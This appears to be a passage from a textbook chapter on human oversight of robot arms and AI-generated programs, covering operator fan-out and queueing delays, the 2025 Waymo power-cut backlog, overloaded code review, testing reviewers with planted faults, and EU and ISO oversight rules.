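The time limit should be based on the physical process, with some margin. Here the software stops the conveyor after 40 seconds instead of waiting 48. If only two seconds are available, the robot should go to the safe state first and ask afterwards.

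A safe state is one in which waiting delays the work but causes no further damage. For this jam, the fingers keep holding the apple, because it could fall if they opened. If the jam involved a person's hand, continuing to squeeze would be dangerous, so the emergency stop needs its own rule for releasing the grip. The team has to choose these states before the robot starts work and test each one on the real arm.

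The two movement options should expire after the 40 seconds. By then, the apple may have slipped or someone may have reached into the tray, so a late answer must not start the arm. The operator would need a new picture and new options.

The operator answers after 15 seconds. The picture shows a twig caught under the gripper's lip, which neither movement would free. The operator chooses "none of these", stops the conveyor, and switches off power to the arm before pulling the twig out. Once everyone is clear, the operator restarts the arm and labels the case "clear by hand". The model had given that action a confidence of only 0.07, so the case scores 0.93, above the threshold of 0.78. The designer adds the twig to the simulation tests and saves the labelled case for the next calibration. If several more twigs turn up that week, the mix of jams has changed, and the team should recalibrate before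 relying on the 85% again.

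## How much human time oversight takes

The operator who found the twig in the packing shed answered the arm's request in 15 seconds. An arm that jams only occasionally takes so little of a person's time that sharing an operator between sheds seems sensible. If 40 sheds in the same valley installed the same arm and hired one remote operator to answer every request for help, each shed would still need someone on site to pull out twigs, which the remote operator can't do.

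The oversight burden is the human time and skill that reviewing and supervising require, plus the delay they cause. The operator's time is simple to add up, but it is easy to underestimate the delay because it can grow much faster than the number of requests.

### How many robots one operator can handle

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops paying attention to it. Interaction time is roughly how long the person then needs to get it working well again. A robot with neglect time $NT$ and interaction time $IT$ takes up this share of the person's attention:

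$$\frac{IT}{NT + IT}.$$

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at once. The shares can't add up to more than one, so it is at most

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

A robot that works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so the fan-out is $9/1 + 1 = 10$. The operator helps one robot while the other nine work.

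Ten is a ceiling, because it leaves the operator no free time and assumes that each robot asks just as the last one is finished. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That would limit the operator to seven robots. They also add the time a robot spends waiting, $WT$, to the formula:

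$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

If each robot waits two minutes for attention, the limit per operator falls from ten robots to $9/3 + 1 = 4$. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. In an experiment with four simulated military drones per operator, counting the waits lowered the estimated capacity by up to 67%, mainly because of unnoticed problems. The estimate still fell by 36% in a highly automated version where the operator only had to deal with exceptions.

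People also misjudge how long they can leave a robot alone. In a user study, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (*Fan-Out Revisited*, 2025) found that this makes the two most common formulas overestimate fan-out. If an operator doesn't trust the robot that can work alone for nine minutes and checks it every four, the formula gives five robots instead of ten. An operator who trusts it too much and returns after twelve minutes leaves it stuck for three minutes.

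A team should measure fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once, with its own operators. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving a person more robots than they can handle and counting, at regular intervals, how many are working acceptably. The team should also count finished work, because slowing a robot down can lengthen the time it can be left alone, which raises fan-out without getting more work done.

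### Why the average hides the wait

Suppose each of the 40 arms needs help once an hour and each request takes the operator one minute. The fan-out formula allows 60 arms, and the operator is busy for 40 minutes an hour, just under the 70% mark. But requests arrive at irregular times, so sometimes three come within a minute and two of the arms have to wait.

A standard model of a queue with one server gives the average wait. If $\lambda$ requests arrive per hour and the operator can answer $\mu$ per hour, the wait before the operator starts on a request is

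$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu - \lambda)}.$$

With 40 requests an hour and an operator who can handle 60, this wait is 1/30 of an hour, or two minutes. If rain across the valley wets the apples and raises requests by 40%, to 56 an hour, the wait becomes $56/(60 \times 4)$ hours, or 14 minutes. The operator still has four free minutes an hour, so a manager who looked only at the daily workload would see no shortage of staff.

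The model depends on several assumptions:

- Requests arrive at random and independently of one another.
- Handling times vary widely around one minute. If every request took exactly one minute, the waits would halve to one and seven minutes.
- The operator answers in order of arrival and never slows down or takes a break.
- The higher rate lasts for hours, long enough for the queue to settle at its new length.
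- Requests keep arriving at the same rate however many arms are waiting.

The last assumption matters most here, because a jammed arm can't jam again until someone frees it. When we account for this, the average wait in the 40-arm fleet is about 1.5 minutes on a dry day and 3.5 minutes on a wet one. The 14-minute figure applies to robots that keep working and sending new requests while earlier ones are still open.

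Even the shorter waits are too long for the shed. The conveyor stops 40 seconds after a jam, and by either calculation about half of the requests on a dry day would still be waiting then. If one event triggered requests from all 40 arms at once, the average wait would be 19.5 minutes and the longest would be 39.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the requests came in a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog. Slow replies added to the congestion in some places. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over,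 and returned them to their depots in waves.

Waymo's account supports the point that a workload staff can normally handle may cause long delays when many requests arrive at once. It can't be used to check the 14-minute figure, because Waymo didn't publish the number of requests or the waiting times. The queue may also not explain all of the delay, since the power cut disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and some cars may have been waiting for a connection.

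The requests weren't independent. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some stalled robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. Handling requests in order of arrival could then leave the car at the front of a jam waiting behind the cars it was blocking. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars.

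Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. After the power cut, it began giving cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This saves human time by leaving more crossings to software. A company that wanted a person to keep making the decision could have a named supervisor confirm the outage once and approve the four-way-stop rule for the whole district, for an hour at a time. The cars would still need to send requests about anything unusual at a junction, such as a police officer directing traffic.

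### The people who answer

Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The ratio of about 43 cars per agent isn't a fan-out, because the agents don't watch particular cars and some of the fleet is always parked. Time per ride is a better measure. Having 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars gave over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride used at most about 1.8 minutes of agents' time, including time spent waiting for requests.

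The figures date from when Senator Edward Markey was asking seven US companies about their remote staff. His office has since called for a federal investigation and limits on how companies use such staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told him that a truck should stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey that its average response time is "a matter of seconds" and that the car resolves most requests by itself before an agent answers. This average is compatible with the December backlog, since one bad day barely changes a yearly average. Waymo withheld its request rates and its ratio of agents to cars as confidential.

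The replies also describe the work:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Working hours | How the company checks their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give advice, which the truck may reject | 12-hour shifts, three or four days in a row | Recorded sessions and performance measures |
| Tesla | Give advice or change the car's path; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | About 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Random audits of help requests |
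| Waymo | Give advice, which the car may reject | Typically nine-hour shifts | Correctness, handling time and a sample of events |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and other complex cases. Agents bring no personal devices to the operations floor and retrain every six months. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain before returning. Waymo also measures how fast agents work, so they have reason both to hurry and to fear errors. All these descriptions come from employers, and none of the three companies published how often its remote staff give wrong advice.

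Short, varied requests should suit people better than the all-day monitoring that Bainbridge warned about. Twelve-hour shifts are harder to justify. Aurora schedules breaks away from the desk and lets staff report fatigue without penalty, but its reply gives no evidence that people answer requests as well in the eleventh hour as in the first.

Driving a robot remotely takes far more of a person's time than advising it. Olsen and Goodrich note that a remotely driven robot has almost no neglect time, the time it can work without attention, so one person can operate only one robot. 1X launched its home humanoid, Neo, with the option for a remote worker to guide it through chores it hadn't learned. If every home booked two hours of this help a week, a worker with 37.5 active hours a week could serve at most 18 homes, and fewer if they all wanted help at the same time, such as after dinner. The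 worker would also see inside the homes, so each household would need to consent.

In Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (2024), an early example between those extremes, one person supervised three to five mobile robots with arms. The project ran more than 20 robots in four office buildings over seven months. The robots collected training data by trying varied tasks, and people remotely controlled some of the 77,000 trials. A ratio from experimental robots in 2024 is weak evidence of how many arms one person can supervise in 2026 when every arm does the same job.

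### Shortening the queue

The most effective way to cut waiting while leaving the decision with the operator may be to make each request quicker to answer. If a clear picture and a short list of options reduced the handling time from 60 seconds to 45, the queue formula would give a wet-day wait of 1 minute 45 seconds instead of 14 minutes. The saving has to come from better requests. Pressing operators to answer faster would also shorten the queue, but it would risk more wrong answers.

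Sharing requests among operators helps too. If two operators each serve their own 40 arms, an arm may wait for one operator while the other is idle. If they share all 80 arms, the same kind of model gives an average wait of 48 seconds on a dry day and just under seven minutes on a wet one. Waymo's agents work from a common pool, though each can answer only the kinds of request they are certified for.

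Pooling can't absorb a surge that reaches everyone at once, but a team can reduce the number of robots at work. Zoox, another robotaxi company that replied to Markey, monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer cars available, call in more people or move requests to another centre. In the valley, parking 12 of the 40 arms during the rain would cut requests from 56 an hour to about 39, but the arms would sort fewer apples.

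Finally, the sheds could give the arms more time. A conveyor with room for four minutes' worth of apples would reduce the share of dry-day requests that miss the deadline from about half to less than a fifth. It would take up some floor space but require no extra operator time.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Designs and programs also queue for review, and at software companies AI has already filled that queue faster than people can empty it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it joins the main program.

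The company reached its target after ten months. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

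Multiplying the shares by the growth in pull requests suggests that people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers, but there were three times as many changes to review. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This suggests that the time for careful review was close to fixed and that the extra work went into approving, although some reviewers may have read a change carefully before approving it without a comment.

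Changes labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same developer in the same month. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He, Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study covers only one company, which had no limit on its AI spending.

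The flat rate of undone changes offers a robotics team little reassurance, because developers can often undo a bad change in minutes but nobody can undo a crash between an arm and a conveyor. Physical tests are also slow, since bruises take at least two days to appear whatever tool the team uses. That slowness does keep the team from releasing too many programs at once. A shed with one arm can't release 60 in an afternoon, however quickly a model writes them. Designers are more likely to be overwhelmed in simulation, where drafts take almost no effort to produce and only the designer's time is limited.

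### Four ways to save review time

Suppose the shed's generator writes 30 draft programs a week and the designer spends 20 minutes reviewing each, mostly watching simulated runs. That takes ten hours a week. If automatic checks reject ten drafts first, reviewing the other 20 takes 6 hours 40 minutes. The designer can then save more time in three ways.

| Method | What the designer reviews | Time per week | What it gives up |
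|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks first | All 20 programs that pass | 6 h 40 min | Practice on obvious faults |
| Checks, then review by risk | Five risky programs in full, and two minutes on each of the rest | 2 h 10 min | Faults in changes that look harmless |
| Checks, then batch approval | Four groups of five similar programs, at 30 minutes a group | 2 h | The odd program that differs from its group |
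| Checks, then sampling | Five programs chosen at random | 1 h 40 min | Any decision on the other 15 |

**Automatic checks first** is the only one of the four options in which a person still fully reviews every program that could reach the arm, so the team at the shed should start with it. The faults that get past the checks will be rarer and harder to see, so the designer may catch a smaller share of them. The team also has to keep the checks from gradually replacing the human review, as automated review partly did at the software company.

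**Review by risk** depends on how the team sorts the changes. The number of altered lines is a poor guide to risk. One of Zhou and colleagues' stacking programs stopped after six boxes because of a seemingly harmless return to a stored home position. It is safer to treat every change to a position, speed, force or tool as risky, and only changes to things like tray labels as low-risk. He, Agarwal and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

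**Batch approval** suits decisions that are the same, such as one program adapted to five identical trays. Software should show the designer how each program differs from the one they examined, because a wrong approval releases five faulty programs instead of one. Batching also delays the first program in a group, which has to wait until the last is ready.

**Sampling** is better at measuring quality than at stopping faults. Waymo and Tesla use it to check their remote staff's work afterward. If one program in 200 is still faulty after the automatic checks, a random sample of five a week will include a faulty one about every 40 weeks. The other 15 programs each week go to the arm without a designer's approval, so the next chance to catch a fault in them is a slow first run.

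The shed could combine these by fully reviewing the five risky programs and three of the other 15 at random. This takes 2 hours 40 minutes, four hours less than reviewing all 20, and saves $120 at the earlier rate of $30 an hour. Whether it is worth doing depends on how well the sorting identifies risky programs. This example assumes that the designer catches 44% of the faults in the programs they review, and that a missed fault causes a $5,000 crash.

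| Share of faulty programs in the risky group | Overall catch rate | Extra crash costs per week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (good sorting) | 37% | $35 |
| 25% (no better than chance) | 18% | $132 |

The shortcut saves the shed about $85 a week if the sorting is good and loses $12 a week if it is useless. The designer would probably not notice the loss, because only about five faulty programs a year get past the automatic checks, and the random sample would then catch one roughly every three years. Before relying on the shortcut, the designer should run the shed's old faulty programs through the sorting rules and count how many end up in the risky group.

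## Testing the reviewers and meeting the legal duties

The packing shed's designer can't tell from ordinary work whether the reviews catch much. Only about five faulty programs a year get past the automatic checks, and a missed one stays hidden until the arm drops fruit or hits something. The published catch rates, from 13% to about 64%, come from other people doing other tasks. The team can measure its own rate by mixing programs with known faults in with the real ones and counting how many the designer flags. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage.

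### Planting faults without endangering anyone

Somebody other than the designer has to prepare the faults, and the engineer who approves the motor is a good candidate. The engineer takes a sound program, changes one thing, and runs the result through the automatic checks. A program that the checks reject is useless for this test, because the designer would never see it in real work. Changes that might get through include treating every tray as empty, opening the fingers slightly too early, and treating two touching apples as one large apple. Faults taken from the shed's own past failures are better still. The set should mix large and small faults, since people tend to miss the small ones.

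The engineer uses the sound programs in the same batches to measure the false alarm rate. When the designer flags one, the engineer must check it before counting a false alarm, because the designer may have found a real fault.

The designer should know that tests happen, but not when. With two planted programs a week among 20 real ones, the team needs 30 weeks to collect 60 results. At 20 minutes a review, the planted programs take 20 hours, or $600 of the designer's time. In return, the designer encounters a fault every few days instead of every ten weeks and learns the answer straight away. Bainbridge thought people need this kind of practice. But about 9% of the programs are now faulty instead of 0.5%, so if people are less watchful when faults are rare, the measured catch rate will be higher than the catch rate for real faults before the tests began.

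A planted fault that reached the arm would be an accident caused by the safety test itself. The shed can prevent this with several barriers:

1. The engineer changes only a review copy. Pressing "accept" sends a program's number to the release software, and planted programs have no number on the release list.
2. Just before loading any program, software compares its fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file's contents) with those of all planted programs and refuses a match.
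3. The screen reveals the planted fault as soon as the designer has given a verdict, so that nobody copies part of the program into another one.
4. The engineer counts the planted programs back in every Friday. Nobody loads a new program until the count is right.
5. Every planted program stays within the speed and force limits that a separate safety controller enforces, so if the other barriers failed, the likely loss would be fruit.

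The team should try to load a planted program while the arm's motors have no power, to see whether the second barrier works.

To test the operator, the team can replay recorded requests for help or stage a jam with a foam apple while everyone is out of the arm's reach. Nobody should plant faults in a running arm for this purpose. The team should record the operator's choice and the share of requests answered within 40 seconds, since an average response time can hide late answers.

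### What 60 planted faults can show

Suppose the designer flags 45 of the 60 planted faults. The measured catch rate is 75%, but another 60 faults would probably give a different figure. A common approximation for the 95% interval, with $\hat{c}$ for the measured rate and $n$ for the number of faults, is

$$\hat{c} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{c}(1-\hat{c})}{n}} = 0.75 \pm 0.11,$$

or roughly 64% to 86%. If the team had planted only 12 faults and the designer had caught nine, the measured rate would also be 75%, but the interval would run from about 50% to nearly 100%.

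The team should plan around the lower end, 64%. If one program in 200 is faulty and a crash costs $5,000, a 20-minute review that costs $10 pays for itself when the designer catches more than 40% of the faults. Since 64% is well above that, this result would justify keeping the review.

A designer who catches all 60 faults in the test could still have a true miss rate of about one in 20, by the same calculation as for a run of apples without a drop.

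These calculations assume that the 60 faults are separate tests of the designer and resemble the real ones. If the engineer used five faults twelve times each, the designer might recognise them by the second month, and the interval would be far too narrow. The average can also hide a serious weakness in catching subtle faults, which are more likely to get past the automatic checks. A designer who catches 29 of 30 obvious faults and 16 of 30 subtle ones scores 75%, so the team should report the two groups separately.

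### Separating skill from caution

A reviewer who flags every program has a catch rate of 100% and is no help at all. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates how well people tell faulty items from sound ones and how readily they raise an alarm. It assumes that each program makes a more or less suspicious impression on the reviewer, who flags it if the impression passes some threshold. Faulty programs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves' centres, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity:

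$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}).$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.50)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. If the designer catches 75% of the faulty programs and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones, the sensitivity is $0.67 - (-0.84)$, or about 1.5. A sensitivity of zero means the reviewer flags the same share of sound programs as faulty ones. By the same formula, the people who judged plans for the ball-carrying robot scored about 1.5, and the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos scored about 1.1.

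Suppose the operator and the engineer take the same test.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 75% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Operator | 90% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Engineer | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |

The operator flags programs more readily than the designer and so catches more faults, but is no better at telling faulty programs from sound ones. The engineer catches the fewest faults but has the highest measured sensitivity (the ability to tell the two apart). The model predicts that if the engineer flagged programs as readily as the designer, who wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones, the engineer would catch about 85% of the faulty ones. But with 60 faulty and 60 sound programs, the 95% interval for the designer's sensitivity runs from about 1.0 to 2.0, so this test can't establish that the engineer is better.

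The remedy for a low catch rate therefore depends on the reviewer's sensitivity. If it is good, the reviewer needs to object more readily, and the team can help by making rejection as easy as acceptance. If it is poor, urging the reviewer to be careful will mostly produce false alarms. Better evidence, such as a simulated run in place of a page of code, is more likely to help.

How cautious a reviewer should be depends on the cost of missed faults and false alarms. In 1,000 programs, five of them faulty, the operator would catch an average of 0.75 more faults than the designer, saving $3,750 in crashes, but would also raise 199 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes 20 minutes to resolve, the extra ones cost $1,990, so the shed is better off with the operator's lower threshold. If each took an hour, the designer's threshold would be better.

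### Why layers don't simply multiply

The designer's review comes after the automatic checks, and it's tempting to multiply the two miss rates. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 programs, 100 of them faulty. The checks catch 80% of the faults, which leaves 20. If the designer catches half of all faults, multiplication predicts that ten will remain:

$$100 \times 0.20 \times 0.50 = 10.$$

That is right only if the faults that get past the checks are as easy for the designer to see as the others. They usually aren't, because the checks remove the obvious ones. If the engineer tested the designer on all 100 faults, the designer might catch 46 of the 80 that the checks also catch, but only four of the 20 that they miss. The test would give a catch rate of 50%, yet the designer would stop only a fifth of the faults that matter, and 16 would remain. The correct calculation multiplies the first miss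 rate by the second layer's miss rate on what the first layer let through:

$$100 \times 0.20 \times 0.80 = 16.$$

The team would have 60% more faulty programs than it expected, so the engineer should plant only faults that have passed the automatic checks.

A second reviewer who looks at the same screen will probably miss many of the same faults. A layer of review adds more when it relies on different evidence. The slow run with wet apples can expose a weak grip that both the checks and the designer missed because the simulator had the wrong friction. The packers can also find bruises without knowing anything about the program.

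Improving one layer can also make the next one look worse. If the team adds an automatic check for touching apples, the designer no longer sees that fault. The designer's catch rate, now measured only on the remaining faults, may drop even though the designer is as good as before and the whole process is safer. So the team should also count the faults that get past every layer.

### Article 14 and the change for machinery

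Under the EU's AI Act, providers must design AI systems classified as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as at 27 July 2026). As far as appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of automation bias, and override its output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control.

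The word "effectively" suggests oversight that works, but Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors, no response time and no test for the people overseeing the system. A provider could warn about automation bias in the manual without checking whether the warning makes anyone review more carefully, which is close to the false reassurance Green criticised. The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

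The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The Omnibus made a bigger change for robots by moving machinery to a different list within the AI Act. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products on the new list. Article 14 isn't among them, so it no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because it is a machine or a machine's safety component. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's high-risk rules, including those on oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this means that, in principle, a machine's manufacturer won't need a separate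 conformity assessment under the AI Act.

The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". Software whose only purpose is automation or better performance doesn't fulfil a safety function. At the shed, this describes the model that sorts apples, unlike the software that stops the arm when a hand comes near. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, so the sorting model could count if the guards don't keep people away from the arm.

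### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use. A shed owner in the EU who joins an arm, a gripper and a conveyor into one working cell would probably be a manufacturer and have to make sure someone carries out a risk assessment.

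Several of its safety requirements limit how much a design may depend on an attentive person:

- Foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations.
- To reduce strain on operators, designers must take account of the need to avoid monitoring that takes lengthy concentration, and a pace of work set by the machine.
- Emergency stops must back up other safeguards and can't replace them. Releasing the stop button must not restart the machine.
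- Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard, and a piece that the machine is holding must not fall.

A design that relied on the operator to watch the arm all day would be hard to reconcile with the first two requirements. Having the operator approve 900 movements an hour at the arm's pace would also conflict with the second.

Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also stay within their defined task and space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must make sure this data is kept for a year. The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it's uncertain whether the term covers a policy that the shed trains once and then leaves unchanged. This matters most if the policy performs a safety function, because an outside body must assess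 safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, according to a European Parliament summary. The shed therefore has a good reason to leave its protective stops to a conventional safety controller.

The rules on remote supervision are stricter for self-driving machines, such as a cart that carries trays around a warehouse. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see its movement and working area, directly or through a camera. The machine must alert the supervisor to danger and must not run when the supervision function is off. Even with a supervisor, the machine's own control system must perform the safety functions. These rules don't cover the shed's fixed arm, but they would be a sensible model for the remote operator who serves 40 sheds.

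The regulation requires some evidence that intervention works. Where applicable, the user must be able to test the safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment needed. For example, a user can press the emergency stop and measure how far the arm travels. This test shows that the button stops the arm, but not whether an operator would press it in time.

### ISO 10218 and proof that the machine stops

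ISO 10218, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, which it treats as a partly completed machine, and ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) covers the finished cell, including the gripper, the guards and remote control. The new edition of the first part adds cybersecurity requirements and a method for measuring the greatest force that some robots can exert. It also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because an arm that is safe to work beside with foam fingers may be dangerous with a blade, so a team can verify only a particular application as safe.

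The standard has sections on emergency stops, protective stops and enabling devices, which generally let a robot move only while someone holds a switch. It also has a section on verification and validation, and a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance. Of the three, it most clearly requires proof that an intervention works, but that proof concerns the equipment. No heading in the first part refers to measuring how often a person notices a fault.

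Following the standard is voluntary, but it has legal value in the EU. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that since 7 September 2026, manufacturers who apply the new edition have been presumed to meet the safety requirements it covers. That presumption comes under the old directive, so a team whose cell enters service after 20 January 2027 should check whether the EU has also listed the standard under the new regulation.

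| Rule | Must a person be able to intervene? | Must someone prove that it works? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, by overriding or stopping a high-risk system | Oversight must be effective, but the article sets no test or catch rate |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, through stop controls, with some exceptions for emergency stops | The user must be able to test safety functions where applicable; there is no catch rate for people |
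| ISO 10218:2025 | Yes, through stops and enabling devices | Yes for the equipment, including measured stopping time and distance |

A team could therefore satisfy the explicit tests in all three and still not know whether its designer catches one fault in five or four in five. Planting faults can measure this, but it can't replace the legal assessment. A team that sells or runs robots in the EU should have a specialist confirm which duties apply.

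### An acceptance list for the shed

Before relying on a reviewer or a safety device, the team should write down what it will accept as proof. The figures here are illustrative.

| Decision | Who decides | Evidence | Time allowed | Measured result | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the motor | Engineer | Load calculation with measured wet friction | Two days | Too few decisions to measure; a second engineer repeats the calculation | New gripper, heavier fruit or higher speed |
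| Release a program to the arm | Designer | Check results, simulated runs and one case the designer chose | 20 minutes of review; the program waits | At least 45 of 60 planted faults caught; at most 12 of 60 sound programs flagged | New designer, generator or automatic check; any real fault missed |
| Free a jammed apple | Operator | Live picture, clip and list of what the arm tried | 40 seconds, then the conveyor stops | At most 3 wrong movements in 60 staged jams | New operator, new options or a new kind of jam |
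| Stop the arm when someone opens the gate | Safety controller | Measured stopping time and distance at full speed and load | Less than a person needs to reach the arm | Every test stops the arm in time; one failure takes it out of use | Any change to speed, load, gripper, layout or safety software |

Designers and the gate are held to different standards because their failures have different consequences. A designer who misses a quarter of the faults is still useful, since the next step is a slow run with nobody within reach of the arm, but a gate that failed to stop the arm that often would be unacceptable. Even after 60 gate tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 5%, so the team also needs the engineering assessment of the safety controller.

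The designer needs a retest after a change of generator, which is easy to forget because the designer hasn't changed. A new model may make different mistakes, and a score of 45 out of 60 on the old model's faults is little evidence that the designer will catch them. The engineer should collect faults from the new model's rejected drafts, keep the kinds that could get past the checks, and build a new test set from them. The team should also schedule a retest every year, in case the designer's attention has slipped without any obvious change.

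Some changes require more than a retest. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine, including its software, is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain new protective measures. A new sorting program that stays within the planned speed, force and reach normally wouldn't qualify. A program that swings the arm beyond its guards might, and the team should repeat the risk assessment before anyone runs it.

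If the designer catches only 30 of the 60 faults, the engineer should review every program that changes a position, speed, force or tool until the designer passes a retest. The designer should work through the 30 missed faults in the simulator, rather than just being asked to take more care. If most of those faults are visible in the simulator but not on the review screen, the team should change the screen before testing the designer again.
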